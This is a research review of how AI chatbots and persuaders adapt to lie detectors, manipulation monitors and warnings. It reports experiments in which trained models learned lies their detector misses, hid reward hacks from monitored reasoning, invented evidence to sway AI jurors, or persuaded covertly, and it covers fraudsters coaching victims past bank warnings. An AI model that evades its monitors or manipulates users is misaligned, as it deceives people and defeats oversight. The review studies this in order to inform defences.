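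Cundy and Gleave trained their detector on 5% of the examples, using correct labels. For the rest, they simulated two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers preferred a lie to the truth unless the detector flagged it. Flagged answers went to expensive reviewers, who preferred the truth. The simulation gave each type of answer a reward.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
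| Truthful answer | 1 |
| Lie that the detector flags | −1 |

These rewards determined how often a reviewer chose the truthful answer over the lie:

chance of choosing the truth = e^(reward for truth) ÷ (e^(reward for truth) + e^(reward for lie))

Reviewers therefore chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, but a flagged lie only about 12% of the time.

A model that couldn't tell which lies would escape detection would have little reason to lie. An undetected lie earns 2, a detected lie earns −1, and the truth earns 1. If the detector catches a share q of lies, lying earns 2(1 − q) − q, or 2 − 3q, on average, which is less than the truth earns whenever q is above one-third.

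Some of the trained models lied far more than this calculation suggests. One model, trained against a detector that caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, lied in 93% of its answers, and the detector missed nearly all of those lies. Training had led the model to tell the kinds of lies that the detector tended to miss.

The result exposes a weakness in the economic models, which usually assume that every lie is equally likely to be caught. A persuader that can learn which lies go unflagged faces a much lower risk than the detector's average catch rate suggests. A fine for each flagged lie would then deter it less than the earlier hotel calculations imply.

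### What kept the models honest

Detector accuracy mattered most for models that could experiment. When the detector's true-positive rate was below about 70% to 75%, more than 85% of their answers were deceptive. Above that range, the deception rate dropped sharply. These three models, each tested on the same 100 questions, show how much the results varied.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during training | Trained model's answers that were lies |
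|---|---|---|
| Model tries out its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| Model tries out its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| Model learns from fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

Models in the first two rows were trained with GRPO, writing several answers to each question and learning from the scores. This gave them many chances to come across a lie that earned a high reward. The model in the last row was trained with DPO, which uses answers already written by someone else. DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic levels of detector accuracy. Having only one pair of answers for each question probably made it hard for them to learn what distinguished undetected lies from the rest.

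Learning from fixed pairs usually produces a less capable model than letting the model experiment, and a developer who cares mostly about performance may not accept that.

Cundy and Gleave also varied how far training could move a model from its starting point. GRPO maximised:

reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance, called the *KL divergence*, measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to possible answers. A higher β penalizes a given change more heavily. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a high β brought the deception rate close to zero, while with a low β about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less.

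Keeping the trained model close to the starting model helped because the starting model was fairly honest. Cundy and Gleave used Llama models that their developer had already trained to be honest. The same restriction would help little if a company started with a model it had trained to deceive.

The deceptive models were still partly detectable. Many of their lies scored too low to be flagged but much higher than truthful answers. A lower threshold could have caught these lies, but it would also have flagged more truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave recommend checking trained models with a separate monitor that was not used in training.

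These results come from one dataset, simulated reviewers and models with at most 8 billion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training. An answer counted as deceptive only if it contradicted the information the model had, so a chatbot that simply left out Hotel A's poor ratings would count as truthful.

### Larger models and unfamiliar text

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest, even though larger models could have been more deceptive because they are better at learning what reviewers reward.

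Part of the improvement came from larger models already being more honest before reinforcement learning began, so the trend may not hold for a company that starts with a model trained to sell. Even with the largest model, one answer in seven was an undetected lie.

The detectors also raised many more false flags on unfamiliar kinds of text. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on other AI models' answers, it could flag more than half of the truthful answers from the model in training. SCI-Defense also performed worse when the kind of text changed, but in that case it missed more attacks. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested only detectors that read a model's internal activity, so their results provide little evidence about software that reads a conversation from outside.

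In both experiments, the detector only affected which answers reviewers preferred. Developers can also subtract its score directly from the reward, which gives the model more precise feedback. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe research in which this led to evasion unless the penalty was large enough or training kept the model close enough to its starting point. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a related result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). After a penalty reached a model's written reasoning in a small training run, the share of its reward hacks (shortcuts that earn reward without properly doing the task) that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

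Counting lies can also miss a change in how often they succeed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that training models on examples graded for deception made their lies succeed more often without clearly making them more frequent. A company's chatbot could therefore become more harmful even if an audit found the same number of false claims as before.

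### Training a model only to persuade

Training can make a model more manipulative even when the company doesn't reward manipulation. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to argue cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. An AI prosecutor had a list of evidence and three turns to persuade an AI juror to convict. After each turn, the juror estimated its probability of voting to convict. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

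Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. When a juror began with a 10% probability of convicting, the model with 4 billion parameters raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after, and the model with 8 billion raised it by an average of 37 before and 86 after.

Wei and colleagues used another AI model to look for 11 manipulative strategies in the prosecutors' arguments. Some distorted the facts, while others pressured the juror. The number of different strategies per case rose by more than 25%. The largest increases were in inventing evidence, misrepresenting real evidence, and pressing the juror to change its belief. Against the sceptical juror, prosecutors invented about one piece of evidence per case before training and more than six afterwards.

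The behavior carried over to tasks the models had not been trained on. The models also made up more facts when persuading a buyer to view a house or a patient to follow nutrition advice.

Honest arguments could also persuade. Appeals to logic, for example, were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. But several manipulative strategies had some of the strongest associations with belief change, and the reward did not distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. Training could therefore increase whichever strategies worked and were easiest to find.

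The models may have invented some of the evidence unintentionally. After training, they were worse at recognising the same fabricated claims as false, especially when Wei and colleagues had them answer as the prosecutor. A detector that looks for internal signs of deliberate lying might miss claims that a model treats as true.

The juror was also an AI. People may respond differently, since manipulative cues did not reliably predict influence in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments. The Old Bailey results are therefore better evidence of what training rewards with a given audience than of what would persuade a human customer.

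### What reduced the manipulation

When Wei and colleagues added definitions of acceptable and unacceptable strategies to the prompt, the untrained models used 6% to 14% fewer manipulative strategies. Also training the models on examples of clean arguments increased the reduction to between 16% and 45%. But these gains shrank once the models were trained to change beliefs. Some models correctly identified a strategy as forbidden in their written reasoning, then used it in their arguments anyway.

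Teaching the models to recognise invented evidence did not solve the problem either. They became almost perfect at the recognition test but used about as many manipulative strategies as before, because false claims still earned a reward.

Penalties worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted points for each manipulative strategy the AI judge found, which cut the number per case by about 55% to 57%. The reduction was 61% to 72% when the models had first trained on clean arguments from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. The penalties mainly reduced pressure on the juror and were less effective at removing distorted facts.

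The penalised models also gained less persuasive power. Their effect on the juror grew by about 26% to 27% without the clean examples and by 31% to 49% with them, compared with 75% or more for the models trained on belief change alone. Combining guidance, examples and penalties gave these small models a balance between persuasion and manipulation similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

The penalty experiment is the closest of these studies to training a chatbot against a manipulation detector, because the judge read only the text and looked for specific tactics. But the same judge supplied the penalties and counted the manipulative strategies afterwards. The models may have manipulated less, or they may have shifted towards manipulation that the judge didn't detect. A different judge, or people who had not seen the first judge's labels, could help distinguish these possibilities.

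### Training the detector too

So far the detector has stayed fixed while the persuader learned. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) let both sides learn in turn. They used Twitter's archives of 20 covert, government-backed influence campaigns. Software agents copied the posting habits of accounts from 12 of the campaigns and were then trained to avoid detection, attract engagement, or both.

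Each agent chose the emotion, type and timing of its next post, and a language model wrote the text. The detector read an account's posts one at a time and decided whether to flag the account, pass it as genuine or keep reading. Tian and Rizoiu ran ten versions of this contest with different starting habits and goals. They then trained a final detector on the resulting agents, starting with the easiest to catch.

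The final detector missed 15% of the adaptive agents, compared with 43% for a detector trained only on the archived campaigns. It also raised slightly fewer false alarms on ordinary accounts, 10% against 12%. But it had trained against these agents, which gave it an advantage in this test.

For a harder test, Tian and Rizoiu stopped updating the detectors and trained new agents for 100 rounds to evade each one. They repeated this for three starting habits among the agents. The table gives the highest miss rate for each detector.

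| How the detector trained | Highest miss rate after renewed adaptation |
|---|---|
| Once, on archived campaigns | 81% |
| In turn with one kind of evasive agent | 64% |
| On all the agents, in random order | 37% |
| On all the agents, from easiest to hardest | 23% |

Training against adaptive opponents clearly helped, but the variety of opponents also mattered. The detector trained with one kind of agent missed 31% of new agents of that kind and 64% of agents of another kind.

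Against the detector that had been trained once, new agents needed only 14 to 41 rounds, depending on their starting habits, to escape detection more than half the time. None reached that level against the final detector within 100 rounds. They might have improved further with more rounds, but a real detector could also have kept learning.

These results concern how accounts behave, whereas AI Watchdog judges what a chatbot writes. The simulated accounts had only a few choices to make before each post, but a manipulative chatbot can vary every word, so the miss rate for text is probably higher than 23%. The agents that sought only engagement became easier to catch, which suggests that hiding may reduce a persuader's influence.

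### A company facing a consumer tool

The maker of a consumer tool would struggle to impose the conditions that kept Cundy and Gleave's models honest. In their setup, the developer wanted an honest model and controlled the whole training process. A manipulative company would choose its own starting model, decide how far training could change it and let it experiment freely. The toolmaker controls only one of the three factors, the detector's accuracy.

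AI Watchdog's true-positive rate of about 87% is above the 70% to 75% range where Cundy and Gleave's models switched to lying. But that range came from one dataset of factual lies and would probably differ for manipulation. AI Watchdog also produced far more false positives than Cundy and Gleave's detector, which could catch about 90% of lies with a false-positive rate of around 1%. Their detector could do this largely because it could read the model's internals and had trained on the same kind of examples.

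A persuader can adapt much more easily if it can check replies against the detector. Anyone can install a public browser extension, including the company whose chatbot it monitors. The toolmaker could slow adaptation by running the detector on its own servers and limiting how many replies each user can check, but this probably wouldn't prevent it. Tian and Rizoiu's agents learned to evade the weaker detectors without seeing their scores or thresholds. They saw only whether monitoring continued and the final classification.

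A company's chatbot could learn to evade the detector without the company consulting the detector or intending the evasion. If customers book Hotel A less often when they see a flag, a chatbot trained on bookings will be rewarded more for replies that escape detection.

The strength of this signal depends on how many customers use the tool. If alerts cut compliance by 18 percentage points, as AI Watchdog's dismissible ones did, and 5% of customers used the tool, overall compliance would fall by only 0.9 points, which might barely affect training. If half of them used it, the drop would be 9 points. A popular tool would therefore give companies more reason to adapt and better data for doing so, which means a good result from a small trial may not last once the tool becomes common.

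Regular updates to the detector would help, but they require examples of manipulation that the current version misses. These would have to come from user reports, independent audits or simulated persuaders. Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest also keeping older and more varied examples in the training data, since a detector that learns from only one kind of opponent can remain weak against others. It is unclear how often to update, because a few dozen training rounds in a simulation don't correspond to any fixed number of days.

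These experiments show that evasion can emerge under certain conditions, but they don't measure how common it is in business or politics. Researchers set up all the training, and none of the studies documents a company or campaign training a persuader against a consumer tool. According to Tian and Rizoiu, even the operators in Twitter's archives were not trying to avoid the detectors.

A large shopping service seems better placed to adapt than most political campaigns. It can have thousands of conversations a day and learn within minutes whether a customer bought the promoted product. A campaign usually can't see how someone votes, so it would have to train on weaker signals, such as donations, surveys or what people say in the chat. But a campaign with direct access to the detector could still train on its results.

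## What does hiding cost persuaders, and how have they adapted in practice?

Persuaders can lose more than half of their influence by hiding their aim, but what remains can still be substantial. In a shopping experiment, a chatbot told to conceal its aim got fewer people to choose promoted books than a chatbot without that instruction, but far more than an ordinary search page did. Persuaders seem to lose much less influence when they replace lies with one-sided facts. Outside the laboratory, fraudsters coach victims to ignore their bank's warnings. British data suggest that banks' defences have reduced some kinds of fraud while other kinds have grown.

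The chatbots in these experiments were hiding from people and had no detector to evade. Fraudsters face real warnings and filters, but without a controlled experiment it is harder to tell why they changed their behaviour.

### A chatbot that promotes books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly picked a fifth of the displayed books to treat as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

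One group used a search page. The other four talked to a chatbot running on one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each group had about 400 people.

| Group | How the software promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | Listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
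| Persuasive chatbot | Steered people towards them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with disclosure | Did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasive chatbot | Steered people while concealing its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Salvi and colleagues measured detection accuracy by asking people which books the software had favoured and calculating what share of the books they named were sponsored. People who had noticed no bias scored zero.

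The neutral chatbot shows how often people choose a sponsored book only because it comes first. Persuasion raised that rate by 34.4 percentage points, and hidden persuasion raised it by 13.8. Hiding therefore removed about 60% of the chatbot's added influence, but the chatbot still persuaded many more people than the search page did. The results did not differ significantly between the five AI models.

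The persuasive and hidden chatbots ran in separate studies about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. But the chatbot with disclosure ran in the same study as the hidden one and also outperformed it by 14.8 points.

Even the ordinary persuasive chatbot was not open about its aim, although it had no instructions to conceal it. Only 22.3% of people noticed any bias in it, and 14.6% noticed any in the hidden chatbot. A company that chose the hidden version would lose about 20 sponsored choices per 100 customers to stop about 8 of them from noticing. That makes sense only if the company loses more than about 2.7 sponsored choices for each customer who notices, for example because the customer never comes back.

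A flagging tool could change this calculation. Suppose that a flag cancels the effect of persuasion, so that people who see one choose a sponsored book 26.8% of the time, and that the tool never flags the hidden chatbot. Once the tool flagged more than about 60% of the ordinary chatbot's attempts, the company would get more customers to choose sponsored books by switching to the hidden version. After the switch, 40.7% of customers would choose one, compared with 61.2% for the ordinary chatbot without flags. The tool would therefore reduce the chatbot's influence even if it never flagged the version customers used. This assumes that customers don't become more trusting when they see no flag.

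The experiment provides little evidence of how much harm any of this does. Books chosen under persuasion were no worse on average, and people in all five groups were about equally willing to keep their choice rather than take a $1 bonus. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in each of the persuasive groups, including the one where the persuasion was hidden. Although hiding made the chatbot less persuasive, people were no happier afterwards.

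### What the hidden chatbot gave up

To find out why the hidden chatbot was less persuasive, Salvi and colleagues compared how the chatbots described sponsored books and other books. The ordinary persuasive chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another book, while the hidden one wrote only 29 more. The hidden chatbot also tailored its praise to the customer's tastes less often and largely stopped giving the other books perfunctory descriptions.

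These changes would also make the chatbot harder for software to catch. AI Watchdog's detector looks for uneven length or warmth, and the hidden chatbot reduced that unevenness. It did so because it was instructed not to let people notice, even though it had no information about such a detector.

One effective tactic declined less. The ordinary chatbot added caveats and warnings to descriptions of unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to descriptions of sponsored ones, and the hidden chatbot did so 38 points more often. Of all the tactics, this one was most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book. It is also hard to flag, since an honest adviser should mention drawbacks too.

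The association doesn't prove that the caveats caused the choices, because the chatbots determined when caveats appeared. They may have added more caveats about a book when a customer was already losing interest in it. But if caveats do work, a chatbot that received feedback on what people notice could drop its conspicuous tactics and keep the caveats. Like the models trained against detectors, it might learn to hide with a loss smaller than 60%.

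### Eight weeks of covert political argument

Political persuaders seem to lose much more by hiding. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. The stealth persuasion was about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone.

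After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began covertly arguing against 1,422 people's views on the policy. It had instructions to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. Everyone else kept the unmodified chatbot, but 632 of them ended the study with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

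Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to changing the minds of about 1% of people with covert argument and 21% with open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect began at almost exactly zero.

The tenfold difference isn't a pure measure of what hiding costs, because the two treatments differed in several other ways.

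The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to the app to create more openings. Among people who did receive the covert argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations. Lack of exposure therefore halved the effect, but even if everyone had received the argument, the effect would have been less than a fifth as large as that of the open conversation.

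Some of the covert argument's effect had probably also faded by the final survey. The researchers measured views immediately after the open conversation, but people might have encountered the covert argument weeks before the survey. Among those who had an opportunity to receive it within a day of the survey, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14. This figure is less reliable because people's own behaviour determined who was in that group.

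The covert arguments were also short, with about 54 words in sentences that named basic income in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition didn't make up for this. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many covert conversations as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but their views moved no further.

The book-selling chatbot had none of these problems. Everyone used it to choose a book, so it could promote one in almost every reply, and people chose straight away. A shopping service would probably lose much less influence by hiding its aim than a political persuader that has to wait for someone to mention taxes.

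This limits the conclusion of Velez and colleagues, who argue that a company would struggle to persuade people both strongly and secretly just by rewriting its chatbot's instructions. That seems right for political subjects that users seldom raise, but less so for shopping. They also deliberately kept their instructions restrained and did not train the model to persuade, so a determined company might do better.

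### Influence and visibility

In both experiments, hiding the persuasion reduced its effect and people's ability to notice it by about the same proportion. Hiding cut the bookseller's added influence by 60% and people's accuracy at detecting it, measured from the neutral chatbot's level, by 59%. The covert political chatbot had about a tenth of the open conversation's effect, and it raised people's sense that it was trying to persuade them by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.55 for the open conversation.

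Two experiments aren't enough to show that persuaders always lose influence in proportion as they become less visible, particularly since the experiments measured visibility in different ways. The chatbots also had no practice at hiding, and one trained to hide might find tactics that influence people without attracting much attention.

Being noticed also hurts a chatbot commercially. People who received covert political arguments were slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations on each measure. During the study, however, they used it about as much as the control group and trusted it no less.

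### What an auditor could find

Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could therefore look for it by asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and checking whether its answers become more political.

This kind of audit avoids some of the difficulty of judging a single reply. Suppose the Paris chatbot recommends Hotel A in prose too balanced for AI Watchdog's detector to flag. If an auditor asked for a hotel 1,000 times and got Hotel A 800 times, despite its higher price and worse ratings, that would still be good evidence of bias. The company could not hide the count by rewording the recommendations.

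Personalisation makes such a bias harder to find. The chatbot in the political experiment argued for basic income with some people and against it with others. If an auditor combined the answers, the two directions might partly cancel out and make the chatbot look balanced. To find the pattern, the auditor would need test accounts showing different political views and a history of ordinary use.

Auditors also need a standard of fairness. Prices and ratings provide a rough one for hotels, but people disagree about what a balanced answer on basic income would contain. An audit also usually comes too late to help someone who has already booked. It could deter a company that fears exposure, but it can't replace a warning during the conversation.

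### From lies to selected facts

A persuader who faces a lie detector or a fact-checker can stop saying false things instead of hiding their aim. To find out how much less persuasive this would make them, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, had language models write news articles that were positive or negative about their subject. Some articles used only true statements, chosen from mainstream news reports to support one side. Others exaggerated facts or made them up.

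The fabricated articles strongly affected readers' feelings and opinions, but no more than one-sided selections of facts did. A persuader who gave up lying might therefore lose almost no influence, and readers would be no better protected.

Other studies disagree about whether truth is more persuasive. Four experiments in *Truth Wins*, with 4,607 human and AI participants in total, found that messages written to be true were more persuasive than those written to be false. *Why Don't People Lie More* concludes that people are wrong to believe truth is more persuasive. Neither result suggests that a persuader would lose much by becoming truthful.

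In the book experiment, the persuasive chatbot rarely made claims that the catalogue showed to be false, and such claims were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. It was much more likely to add flattering claims that nobody could check against the catalogue, such as how well critics had received a book. A tool that caught every provable lie would therefore have missed most of its methods.

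How much a persuader must sacrifice to evade a detector therefore depends on what the detector looks for. A chatbot can get past a lie detector by choosing its facts carefully, but to get past a detector that looks for uneven treatment, it has to give up some of the unevenness, which the book experiment suggests is a bigger sacrifice.

Selecting true facts works only if enough of them are favourable. Allen and colleagues took theirs from real news coverage, which usually contains some that support each side. A company promoting an overpriced hotel can still mention its location or breakfast. But a fraudster selling shares in a company that doesn't exist has no favourable facts to select and must keep lying.

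### How fraudsters deal with bank warnings

Fraudsters have instead tried to make people ignore warnings. In Britain, banks and regulators have studied this closely in *authorised push payment* fraud, where a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account. Banks may warn the customer before the payment goes through, as a flagging tool would warn someone before they follow a chatbot's advice.

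*The psychology of scams*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that scammers often coached victims to ignore these warnings and led many to dismiss their own doubts. This resembles inoculation against the bank's warning, because the victim hears about it in advance, along with a reason not to believe it, and so isn't surprised when it appears.

Warnings also have weaknesses unrelated to coaching. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, notes that people may already feel committed by the time they reach the payment screen and want to get it over with. People can also get used to warnings on routine payments and stop noticing them. Axiom Economics suggests reserving warnings for risky payments and placing some earlier, on the marketplace or messaging app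 where the fraud begins. These suggestions come from general research on decision-making, not from a trial of bank warnings.

The banks' own figures suggest that their defences work against some frauds and not others. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the industry's trade association, separates payments that a criminal diverts from payments to a recipient who was dishonest all along. In the first kind, a homebuyer might mean to pay a solicitor but use account details sent by a criminal. In the second, the money goes to the recipient the payer intended, such as a fake investment firm.

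| | Diverted payments | Dishonest recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of losses in 2020 | More than half | Less than half |
| Share of losses in 2025 | 24% | 76% |
| Losses in 2025 | £139 million | £437 million |

Losses from diverted payments fell by at least a third over this period. Banks now check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the account, and a mismatch can expose the fraud. The check is much less useful when the customer trusts a fake investment firm, because the name may well match. UK Finance says such customers are likely to go ahead despite warnings. Losses to dishonest recipients rose by 35% in 2025, and total losses from both kinds of fraud rose by 19%.

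This would be expected if criminals had moved to frauds that the defences handle badly, but it doesn't prove that they did. Fake investments might have become more common anyway. Victims can take years to realise that an investment was fake, so some of the 2025 losses come from older frauds. And UK Finance wants technology companies to share the cost of fraud, which gives it a reason to emphasise frauds that begin online.

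### Whether the defences still reduced harm

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) gives a more encouraging result by assigning each fraud to the month it took place, whereas UK Finance uses the date the bank closed the claim. It found that the value of fraud on Britain's main instant payment system was about 21% lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year.

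From that October, banks had to reimburse most victims, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The largest reductions came at firms that previously had the highest fraud rates, which suggests the new incentive mattered. But the rules applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics also could not count long-running frauds that victims had not yet reported, and it thinks some criminals may have moved to payments the rules don't cover.

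Banks' defences as a whole therefore probably reduce harm, even though criminals adapt to them. How much warnings contribute is unknown, because the evaluation tested the reimbursement rules, and banks strengthened several defences over the same period.

According to Frontier Economics, the rules also let a bank refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent in ignoring a clear warning, unless the customer was vulnerable. So if a fraudster coaches someone to dismiss a warning, that person might also lose their refund. Banks therefore have a reason to show warnings even if few people heed them. A chatbot's maker could similarly welcome flags that shift the blame for a bad decision onto the user.

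Some defences don't depend on the victim believing a warning. British banks train branch staff to recognise signs of fraud and call the police. In one case UK Finance describes, two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 and came back to the bank for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested the roofers. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million in losses in 2025. Since October 2024, banks have been able to hold suspicious payments for longer while they investigate. A flag on a chatbot's reply, by contrast, leaves the decision to someone the manipulator may already have prepared for the warning.

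### Filters, passcodes and smaller rewards

Spam filters also push scammers to adapt. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) examined more than a million of British mobile users' reports of suspicious texts over four months in 2024, and identified about 213,000 scam texts. Most of the scam texts that had got past the mobile networks' filters contained no link. The researchers suspect this is because the industry has become good at blocking scams that use links.

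That doesn't necessarily mean scammers stopped sending links. If a filter blocks texts with links, most of the texts that get through will have none, even if scammers haven't changed anything. But the researchers also describe a growing number of texts that ask people to call a number, and others that just start a conversation. A filter that checks only the first message may miss the fraud, because it comes later in the conversation.

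The study did not measure how much money people lost, so it can't show whether the filters reduced harm overall. The filters may have made scams more expensive to run, since somebody has to answer the calls. Scammers could avoid much of that cost by using AI to talk to victims.

Card fraud provides better evidence of how adaptation affects losses. Banks now often send customers a one-time passcode to confirm an online purchase, and criminals have responded by tricking people into revealing it. According to UK Finance, the passcodes and other checks have still reduced the average loss. For purchases made with stolen card details, most of them online, the average fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025.

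Criminals made up for this by defrauding more people. The number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, and total losses hardly changed, at £432 million in 2016 and £424 million in 2025. People also spent more on their cards over this period, and losses from all kinds of card fraud fell by about a third relative to spending. The checks seem to have kept losses from growing with card use, but they did not end this kind of fraud.

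A company with a hidden persuasive chatbot could compensate in the same way. At the rates in the book experiment, it would need to reach about two and a half times as many customers as a company using the ordinary persuasive chatbot to gain the same number of extra sponsored choices. That would be a serious obstacle for a human sales team, but a chatbot can hold more conversations at little extra cost.
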